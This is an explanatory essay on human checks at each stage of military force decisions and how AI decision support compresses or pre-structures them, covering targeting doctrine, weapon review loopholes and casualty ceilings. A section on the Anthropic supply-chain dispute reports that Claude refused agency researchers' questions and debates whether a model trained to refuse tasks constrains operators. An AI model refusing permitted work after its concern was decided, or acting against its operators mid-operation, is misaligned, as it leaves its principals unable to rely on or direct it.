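# Human judgement at each stage of a decision to use military force, and what AI does to it

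## The steps between having a weapon and using it

Force employment means the actual use of military force, as distinct from owning the means to use it. Before an aircraft fires a missile in wartime, officials have approved that type of missile for service, a government has decided to fight, commanders have set rules on whom their forces may attack, analysts have proposed a target, other staff have checked it, and an officer has ordered the strike. Afterwards, someone examines what the missile hit. Each decision leading to the strike can serve as a human check, a point where a person can stop, delay or change a use of force.

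Computers have helped with some of these decisions since the 1970s, when decision-support software relied on intricate decision trees (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). Newer systems learn from data. They pick out tanks and aircraft in live video, sift intercepted calls and social media posts and, according to their makers' advertising, draft the briefings that officers read. Armed forces want these systems largely for their speed. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and armed forces have long tried to complete that loop faster than the enemy. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how military organisations work with robots, describes a "fundamental tension" between that wish for speed and the need for human control inside the loop. The tension is sharper for some decisions than for others.

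### The chain in order

The first stage is weapon approval, in which officials, testers and lawyers decide whether forces may field a weapon and for what uses. This often happens years before any war. Political leaders then decide to fight and set the aims and limits of the operation. The third stage is setting the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, against whom and with whose approval troops may use force.

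Within those limits, analysts nominate targets, such as a bridge, a radar or a person. During target validation, staff confirm that a proposed target matches its description on file and that their forces may lawfully attack it. At strike approval, a commander decides whether to attack this target, now, with this weapon. The commander has a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the harm the strike will do to civilians and civilian objects. A pilot, gun crew or drone operator then carries out the order or breaks off the attack. The last step is battle damage assessment, a review of what the weapon hit and with what effect.

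The first three decisions each apply to many strikes, while the last five recur for every target. An error in the rules of engagement therefore affects a whole campaign, while an error at validation may destroy a single building.

Military staffs have their own names for the later part of this chain. The most detailed public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual for targeting by forces from more than one service. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised the manual in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but the 2018 text is still the latest available to the public.

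That text sets out a targeting cycle, the procedure that runs from setting objectives to assessing results, in six phases:

1. The commander issues objectives and guidance, including who may validate targets.
2. Staff develop targets. They study an enemy system such as air defence or fuel supply, work out which parts matter most, and build a file on each.
3. Planners match weapons to targets and estimate the effects, collateral damage among them.
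4. The commander approves, rejects or modifies a ranked list of targets, and subordinate headquarters assign forces to it.
5. Units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. Staff assess the results, which feed the next round.

Phases can overlap, and staff often return to an earlier one.

The other model runs inside the fifth phase and has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sensors detect something that might be a target. Operators establish what and where it is, keep it in view, decide whether and how to attack it, attack, and take a first look at the damage. Most of the deciding happens in the target step, which covers validation, the legal check, the choice of weapon, the collateral damage estimate and the approval.

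| Stage | Who usually decides | Joint targeting cycle | Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon approval | Officials, testers, lawyers | Before the cycle | Before the sequence |
| Decision to fight | Political leaders | Before the cycle; shapes phase 1 | Before the sequence |
| Rules of engagement | Political leaders, senior commanders | Limits on every phase | Limits on the target step |
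| Target nomination | Analysts | Phase 2 | Find, fix, track |
| Validation | Validation board or operations staff | Phase 2 | Start of the target step |
| Strike approval | Commander or a delegate | Phases 3 and 4 | End of the target step |
| Execution | Units and crews | Phase 5 | Engage |
| Assessment | Intelligence and operations staff | Phase 6 | Assess |

In the table, "nomination" means an analyst proposing something for study. US staffs also use the word for a later step, when a commander puts an already validated target forward for attack. Other organisations divide the sequence differently. The US Army, for example, uses four steps (decide, detect, deliver, assess), as Jesse Crifasi, a retired targeting officer, explains in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

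### Planned and fleeting targets

When planners single out a target such as a fuel depot weeks ahead, half a dozen groups may handle its file before a pilot sees it. Analysts study the supply system the depot belongs to and open the file. If the commander thinks the depot might be something else, or might also serve civilians, the intelligence agencies can vet it. A validation board checks it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and puts it on the target list, or on a separate list if restrictions apply. A subordinate commander then proposes it for a particular period. Staff rank it against other proposals, the joint commander approves the list, and air planners choose aircraft and aimpoints. If expected collateral damage exceeds the limit set for the theatre, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

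A missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel is not handled like a planned target. The Joint Chiefs call attacking it dynamic targeting, as opposed to deliberate targeting. They apply the same general standards of diligence to both, but acknowledge that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail before the attack. An aircraft that can both detect and strike a target may complete the sequence with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process."

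Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in how much time planners have, not in the kind of target. The US Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones, because planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets if they learn of them early enough. Fleeting targets get the least scrutiny when nobody expected them. Others are already on a validated list but were not selected for attack that day.

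For the most urgent cases, the Joint Chiefs advise commanders to decide as much as possible beforehand, including which targets justify haste, how much risk to civilians is acceptable, and who may approve an attack. The officer on duty then applies a judgement that someone else made earlier without seeing the place to be attacked. For a planned target, crews and operations staff go through the same six steps on the day to confirm the earlier decision, and sometimes they cancel it.

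If everyone involved in a decision to use a weapon relies on the same database entry, a mistake in that entry defeats every check at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it means that adding more people does not always make the decision safer.

### Three legal rules that call for judgement

The law of war contains many flat prohibitions that a soldier can apply without much thought, but three of its rules require judgement. The standard treaty text for these three is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions.

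Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule is absolute, but applying it means deciding whether a person or object is military or civilian, often from above and from old information. Buildings change use, and civilian and military sites stand side by side, as at Minab in Iran, where a strike on an elementary school next to a naval base killed an estimated 120 children.

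Proportionality applies even when the target is military. It forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause civilian death, injury or damage excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. No treaty provides a formula for weighing the two. The test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. A strike can therefore be lawful even if it turns out worse than expected, and a reckless strike is still unlawful if it happens to harm no civilians. A collateral damage estimate covers only the expected civilian harm, and the Joint Chiefs instruct that such decisions shall not rest "solely" on a "mechanistic or numeric process".

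The rules on precautions in attack require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce incidental harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. What is feasible depends partly on time, since a crew with thirty seconds cannot watch a building the way a crew with an hour can. It is harder to say whether a force that chose to hurry can use lack of time as a defence.

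Suppose ammunition trucks have parked beside a market. Deciding whether they are ammunition trucks is a matter of distinction. Waiting until they leave town or the market closes is a precaution. Proportionality governs any remaining harm to civilians if the trucks stay and the attack cannot wait.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and "the loop"

Public argument about military AI has centred on autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines these as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Such weapons need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines among them. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions but leaves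 the formal decision to a person. It may describe (flagging a vehicle in an image), predict (where a unit will move next) or recommend (which target to strike first).

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian car for a military one will attack it unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system kills nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. That person therefore has to be able to challenge or disregard the output. Autonomous weapons operate only during execution, while decision-support software can be used for target lists, weapon choice, tracking and damage assessment. Blanchard and Bruun think its use for setting a campaign's overall goals is still more aspiration than fact.

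The same weapon can fall on either side of the line, depending on how a military chooses to run it. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a similar case, Anduril's Altius drones. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and the company has marketed them with an operator only supervising, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to engage.

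These arrangements are usually described as having a person in, on or out of the loop. A person is in the loop if the weapon will not attack until that person acts. A person is on the loop if they watch and can intervene, but the attack goes ahead if they don't. A person is out of the loop if nobody supervises the weapon after it is activated. The Pentagon's corresponding terms are, roughly, semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons.

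People use the labels loosely. Crifasi's article for the Modern War Institute insists that commanders remain the final arbiters of lethal force and calls this "human-on-the-loop" decision-making, though a final arbiter is in the loop by any ordinary definition. The unpublished 2026 manual, as NDTV reports, describes current practice as systems "in which a human initiates actions" and foresees others "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That is a move from in to on. A Pentagon official told the same reporters that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", which leaves open which decisions are critical. (Governments have argued for years over better wording for human control.)

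Even when the labels are used carefully, it can be unclear what the person chose. Under Pentagon policy, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular tank formation. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm launched at a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear under the policy whether the operator's choice still covers each tank wherever it has gone.

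The larger limitation is that all three labels describe only the last step, between selecting a target and firing at it. Decision-support software leaves a person in the loop by definition. That label applies whether an officer studied the target file for a day or read a summary for twenty seconds, and whether the officer chose freely or from a list that a machine wrote. In their 2026 policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on weapon autonomy does not cover decision support. They reject the presumption behind this gap, that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact.

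### Compression and pre-structuring

Compression is one of two changes that can remove the judgement from a decision even though a person still makes it. It means giving someone less time to make a decision, or more decisions to make in the same time. An officer with an hour to decide on six targets has ten minutes for each, but only one minute for each if there are sixty targets in the same hour.

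The time available for human judgement can be compressed far from any battlefield. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed a memo on weapons for use against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that reviewers should finish the legal review of such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Ten days may be ample for a simple device, but the target still compresses review because it applies equally to complicated ones.

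Pre-structuring means fixing what a person will decide about by selecting, ranking or summarising the options and evidence beforehand. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a hypothetical example. Analysts ask a system to find targets, and it returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and a collateral damage estimate for each. An analyst picks one and requests strike options. Then the target prepares to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already on station, and the system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius. The commander and the military lawyer must now weigh the greater danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. They have a real choice, but the software has already determined which sites made the list, which ranked highest, and which attacks were offered. A person may never have looked at a site it ranked two-hundredth.

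Human staff also shape decisions before they reach the commander. Under the 2018 manual, targeting staff condense each target folder into a short brief for planners, and the commander typically hears a summary of the plan. A commander can ask a staff officer why a site is on the list, but this distinguishes staff from software less clearly than people usually suggest. Wood and colleagues note that Palantir, an American software company, claims users of its MetaConstellation system can question it in plain English about its outputs, and staff officers have sometimes defended bad briefs. Pace and scale are stronger grounds for concern, because software can produce recommendations faster than anyone can independently verify them, and being able to ask questions then helps little.

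Time pressure and reliance on summaries reinforce each other. An officer with one minute per target has to rely on a summary, and good summaries make it possible to demand a decision every minute. Neither result is inevitable, however. Blanchard and Bruun observe that software that relieves people of reading raw intelligence also gives them room for harder thinking. Commanders choose whether to use the time saved to examine the same targets more closely or to attack more of them.

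### When a human check constrains force

A person's presence at some point in the chain is weak evidence that the person can affect anything. A human check constrains force under five conditions:

1. The person has the relevant information.
2. The person has enough time to use it.
3. The person has the authority to refuse.
4. The person is willing to refuse.
5. A refusal changes what happens.

Refusal in this sense includes sending a target back for more work, demanding a smaller weapon, or waiting for a street to clear. Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. An officer with no power to refuse cannot change the decision, even with a full file and plenty of time to read it. A commander with complete authority can still approve the wrong strike in good faith if the summary is misleading.

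Pre-structuring mainly affects the first condition and compression the second. Both can also affect the fourth, because a person who has seen little and must answer quickly has few grounds to contradict a confident recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough independent checking, also makes the person less likely to contradict it.

A reviewer's willingness to refuse a request also depends on how hard refusing is. Under Hegseth's memo, anyone who rejects a request concerning counter-drone weapons must sign an explanation, which goes to a joint task force. Having to give reasons can improve decisions and expose lazy obstruction. But if approval requires no equivalent signature, the rule also makes approving easier than refusing, even though the reviewer's formal authority hasn't changed.

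The fifth condition can fail by design. Intelligence agencies use their expertise to vet doubtful targets, and the Joint Chiefs intend this vetting to clarify risk and uncertainty. But under the Joint Chiefs' own rule, the agencies' answer does not restrict the commander's authority to attack. An analyst's report that a supposed barracks is probably a clinic is therefore advice, and it becomes a check only if the commander or a validation board acts on it.

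## Approving, testing and legally reviewing a weapon

Weapon approval is the earliest human check, and officials usually have months for it. They can refuse a system or send it back for redesign before troops depend on it or anyone is in danger from it. But they must judge how the weapon will behave in a war that has not started.

The most detailed public procedure is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It was first issued in 2012, and this section describes the 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never formally defined "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon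 is used.

The directive sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved. It does not require a person to approve every attack, though some people think it does. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cited it to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

### How the Pentagon reviews an autonomous weapon

The service or agency that wants a weapon first works out whether senior officials must review it. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. Supervised autonomous weapons are exempt if they defend bases, vehicles or ships by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. Systems that apply non-lethal force to equipment, such as jammers, are also exempt. Other autonomous weapons need the review, including any that select people as targets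 for lethal force.

The difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be small. Under the directive, a drone sent against a particular tank formation is semi-autonomous, but one sent to find any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a "specific target group".

The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development starts. They must verify that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and keeps each engagement within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must break off the engagement or request input from the operator. The officials also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

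Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research official, and the three examine the test results. Testers must have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and looked for unintended behaviour. They must also have shown that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon to correct such behaviour. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions off. Somebody must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's data, use and surroundings, and the lawyers must have finished their review.

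The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need".

It is hard to find public evidence that this procedure has ever stopped a weapon.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". After the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons they had reviewed or would review. The review may still influence weapons that never undergo it, if developers keep an operator in control partly to avoid it. Or the exemptions may be so broad that the review seldom applies. Outsiders cannot tell which is true without a published count of reviews, refusals and waivers.

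### What changed in 2023, and what has happened since

The 2023 version kept the structure of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) but tightened some rules and loosened others.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that are not weapons | Not among the listed exclusions | Expressly excluded |
| Supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Senior review | Exempt if they attack only objects |
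| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other operational limits |
| Changes to an approved weapon | Retesting | Retesting, and a new senior review if the change is substantial |
| Legal review in an urgent case | No waiver possible | No such exception in the waiver clause |

The 2023 directive no longer explicitly bars waiving the legal review. This may matter less than it seems, because a separate paragraph still requires the services to ensure legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they acquire or modify. A waiver may also be easier to request, because any one of four officials can now ask alone, while the 2012 wording can be read as requiring three to ask together.

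In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, and yearly reviews after that, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline fell in early September. No new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

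### Legal review under Article 36

For most countries, the duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol. It requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers usually start with specific bans, such as those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers. They then ask whether the weapon causes suffering that serves no military purpose, and whether forces can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. A favourable answer clears the weapon for its expected use but doesn't clear any particular attack.

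The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. More than 170 states have ratified it, but surveys of state practice have generally found only about twenty states, or fewer, with a known review procedure. The true number may be higher, because Article 36 prescribes no method and does not oblige states to publish anything. This also means that outsiders cannot check a state's claim that it complies.

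Autonomy makes the lawyers who review a weapon more dependent on the engineers who test it. The blast radius of an artillery shell hardly changes in service, but an autonomous weapon's ability to tell a tank from a tractor can vary with its training data, the weather and the latest software update. A legal opinion on such a weapon can be no more reliable than the tests it is based on. Senior officials rely on the same tests, so there is a risk of common-cause failure, in which a fault that the testers missed passes both the legal review and the officials' review.

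### Ways round the check

The simplest way for a system to avoid the senior review is not to count as a weapon. Software that ranks targets, such as the Pentagon's Maven, carries no explosive, and commanders can use it without the directive's tests even if its output largely determines which buildings they attack. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the AI-enabled chain from sensor data to target choice as a weapon system in its own right. The directive's rules on testing and on data sources that staff can audit would then apply, but the senior review might not. The directive exempts semi-autonomous systems from that review, including those that find and prioritise targets for an operator to choose from.

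The exemption also depends on how developers intend a weapon to work, which may differ from what it can do. Commanders must get approval before using an exempt weapon more autonomously, but by then they already have it, and they have the most to gain from ignoring the limit. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone shows how actual use can differ from intended use. Its manufacturer says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya without a data link to an operator, which led some analysts to call it fully autonomous. Just Security notes that the manufacturer disputes this.

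A weapon's software changes after approval. The directive requires a new senior review if changes to the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it substantially outside what officials approved. The service that owns the weapon has to submit it for this review, but the directive gives no measure of "substantially". Several updates could each fall below the threshold and together produce a different weapon. Hardware changes have raised a similar problem. According to Human Rights Watch, critics complained that early armed drones escaped proper review because they had entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft.

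Since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon has required its software teams to treat AI-written code as unverified and to have a person approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Whether this safeguard works will depend on how much code each reviewer has to read.

No test procedure can rule out wrong attacks in war. Suppose a weapon completes 300 independent trials without attacking a wrong target. Testers can then be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%, since a weapon with a 1% error rate would still pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty. Over 10,000 wartime engagements, a 1% rate would mean about 100 wrong attacks. The 1% bound also holds only if wartime conditions resemble the trials, and an enemy who studies the weapon will try to make them differ. The directive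 lists jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure.

### The pressure for speed

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a strategy memo directing the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force across all its components. His later orders apply the same priority to approvals. The September memo on counter-drone weapons, with its ten-day target for legal reviews, also bars services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. ExecutiveGov reports that approvers are to give interim permission when tests suggest low or manageable risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Another September memo launched Project Agincourt, which includes a new process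 for buying autonomous systems, built around rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

The case for haste is serious, because troops under drone attack can die while paperwork delays a defensive system. The counter-drone memo's request that commanders weigh that risk is reasonable. Repeating an identical test also protects nobody. The case is weaker for an offensive weapon, because a mistake may harm civilians who gain nothing from the weapon's early arrival.

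An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, gives some indication of how well the Pentagon's existing safeguards are working. The auditors surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools to identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. This last answer is the most worrying, because monitoring is how the military would discover a fault that testing missed. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the division that helps manage training on these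 principles had filled only three of its ten posts, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

### The supplier as a further check

A company can also refuse some military uses of its product by prohibiting them in its contract. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, reports that on 24 February Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept such a term within three days. The company refused on 26 February, and on 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, a finding that let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems.

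The Pentagon argues that the law should decide what the military may do, and that the military cannot rely on software that might refuse an order in combat. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. According to Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026), the company argued in court that the government was punishing it for its views, and has since warned that other companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

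The courts split, partly because Hegseth had used two statutes. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic under the first statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and also found unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under the second statute, which covers risks from "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a more critical reading, points out that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals the court cited.

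The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

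Whether a company should hold such a veto depends on when it can use it. If a supplier states its limits before signing, the Pentagon can buy elsewhere and troops don't lose the software in battle. A supplier that could switch software off during an operation would have power over soldiers' lives without answering to voters or to the chain of command. Trump reasonably seeks to rule out that power in his June memorandum. But the memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* interprets this as aimed at suppliers that want any limits on use. A model trained to refuse certain tasks falls somewhere between limits stated before signing and a shutoff during an operation, because the company's limits are built into the product. Testing before fielding should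 reveal such refusals, along with any other behaviour that troops need to know about.

Limits that a supplier sets in advance are a useful but weak check. The maker of a model often knows its weaknesses better than the buyer does. Terms that allow "any lawful use" are only as strict as the law, and the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive. But a supplier may know little about the operation, and it can relax its terms for commercial reasons. Anthropic's two limits also did not cover most of the targeting cycle. According to NOTUS, Claude helped with 1,000 attacks in the first day of the war with Iran. The Pentagon can also replace a supplier that refuses. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the Pentagon has signed classified deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

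Companies should be free to decline military work, or to set terms for it in advance, without being treated as saboteurs. Only legislation can set a limit that binds every supplier and outlasts any one contract. Horowitz favours a statute that would secure the human role in decisions to use force, and a Senate bill would partly do this.

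## Deciding to fight and setting limits on force

Before anyone proposes a target, political leaders decide whether to use force, what it should achieve and how quickly to act. They and their senior commanders then set the rules of engagement and decide how far down the ranks to delegate approval of strikes. Together, these decisions largely determine which buildings and people the military will attack.

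One example is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that the Trump administration expected a quick victory and played down the risk that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz. Planners who took that risk seriously might have targeted the Revolutionary Guard's small boats before the regular navy's larger ships. An officer who checks whether a ship on the target list is a frigate cannot correct such an assumption, because the list already reflects it.

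### How high a strike must go for approval

Requiring approval from higher up gives more people a chance to refuse a strike. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a strict example from a leaked 2013 study of American drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia. In 2011 and 2012, seven decision-makers, including the president, had to agree to a strike there, and any one of them could stop it. Commanders also had to confirm from two independent kinds of intelligence that the target belonged to an approved terrorist group. That rule may have mattered as much as the seven approvals, because it gave some protection against a single error defeating several checks at once.

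Such a procedure suits a campaign with few strikes. The war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria had many. From late 2015 the Pentagon let its commander there, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, approve strikes that might kill civilians. According to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), those decisions had previously gone to Central Command, the headquarters for the whole Middle East, and the delay could mean missing a fleeting target. MacFarland's deputy could also approve them, a spokesman said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*. The riskiest strikes still went to the White House for approval.

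In November 2015 the coalition dropped 3,227 bombs, more than a hundred a day. No president could weigh each one, but senior leaders could decide in advance which strikes they wanted to hear about.

### Ceilings on expected civilian deaths

For years American forces used a number, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, to decide who had to approve a strike. It was the maximum number of civilian casualties an operation could be expected to cause without approval from senior leaders, as BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* explains. Staff compared it with the collateral damage estimate for each strike, and if the estimate was higher, the commander had to ask a superior. A strike within the cut-off could still be unlawful, because an attack expected to kill two civilians can be disproportionate if the target has little military value.

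Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told the trade publication Defense Daily how the ceilings began. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house. A Central Command lawyer forbade the strike because the four people around him might be civilians. Gersten, who ran the drone cell, insists they were bodyguards. Omar drove away and American forces never caught him. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree in advance how many bystanders a strike could put at risk, so that a commander who saw four under a ceiling of six could fire without further argument.

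By this account, the ceiling started as a way to overrule hesitant lawyers. Later it also worked as a restraint, and how strong a restraint depended on how high it was set.

| War and period | Ceiling on expected civilian deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily |
| Iraq, from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, 2010 | 9 | Military Times |
| Much of the Obama administration | 0 for most targets | Defense Daily |
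| Parts of Iraq and Syria, by April 2016 | Up to 10 | Military Times |

The law of proportionality was the same in these campaigns, but leaders differed in their view of what each war was worth and how much harm the local population would tolerate. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) said more bluntly that the limit varied by region "for political reasons".

A ceiling of this kind applies to each strike separately, so it does not limit total expected deaths across strikes. With a ceiling of five, expected deaths could reach 500 over 100 strikes, or 5,000 over 1,000, before anyone had to ask a superior. Real totals would be far lower, since most estimates fall well below the ceiling.

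There is some evidence that strict ceilings held commanders back. Soon after the bombing of Syria began in 2014, American officers had located seven buildings that Islamic State used as its headquarters in Raqqa. A retired officer told Military Times that commanders put all seven off limits because civilians were too close.

The appeal to a superior looks much weaker. Gersten remembered waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a ceiling of 15, and said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". Austin may have approved whatever reached him, or commanders may have woken him only when they had a strong case and dropped the doubtful strikes without asking. A log that included the abandoned requests would help to settle which explanation is right.

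The ceiling also protected civilians only if the estimate was accurate. On 17 March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul brought down a building and killed more than 100 civilians. The Pentagon said the bomb had set off explosives planted by Islamic State. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. Bad weather had kept video surveillance off the building for two days. Eleven days after the strike, Human Rights Watch's *Iraq airstrike vetting changes raise concerns* (2017) warned that changes to the approval procedure might be putting civilians at risk.

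The Pentagon dropped the ceilings from its doctrine in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, says lower ceilings led to fewer deaths. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, thinks the zero limit prolonged the war and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Both effects are plausible, and the Pentagon has done little to measure either. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter, told Defense Daily that the military never checked its forecasts of civilian deaths against the actual numbers.

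### The loosening of 2025

In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the new US defense secretary, met the leaders of US Africa Command in Germany and signed a directive easing limits on airstrikes and commando raids outside conventional battlefields. Commanders could now attack a wider range of people than under President Biden, when strikes typically targeted senior leaders of terrorist groups. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that commanders also no longer needed case-by-case approval from Washington. Hegseth confirmed the change by reposting a CBS story about it with the word "Correct". It is unclear whether other commands received the same directive, or whether one refusal can still stop a strike.

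The argument for the change was that it would let forces strike faster. An official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) said that White House involvement had made forces too slow to hit fleeting targets such as terrorists. The White House blamed "Biden-era bureaucracy" in a statement to the Washington Examiner (*Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes*, 2025). A senior defence official told CBS News that faster approval could weaken terrorist groups sooner but also made flawed decisions and civilian deaths more likely.

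Strikes in Somalia rose about sixfold afterwards. ProPublica reports 21 strikes and 189 deaths there in 2024, and at least 125 strikes and as many as 359 deaths in the first year of Trump's second term. The average fell from nine deaths per strike to about three. That would fit a move towards smaller groups and less important people, although the totals do not separate fighters from civilians. The directive cannot explain the whole increase, because the administration also wanted a more aggressive campaign.

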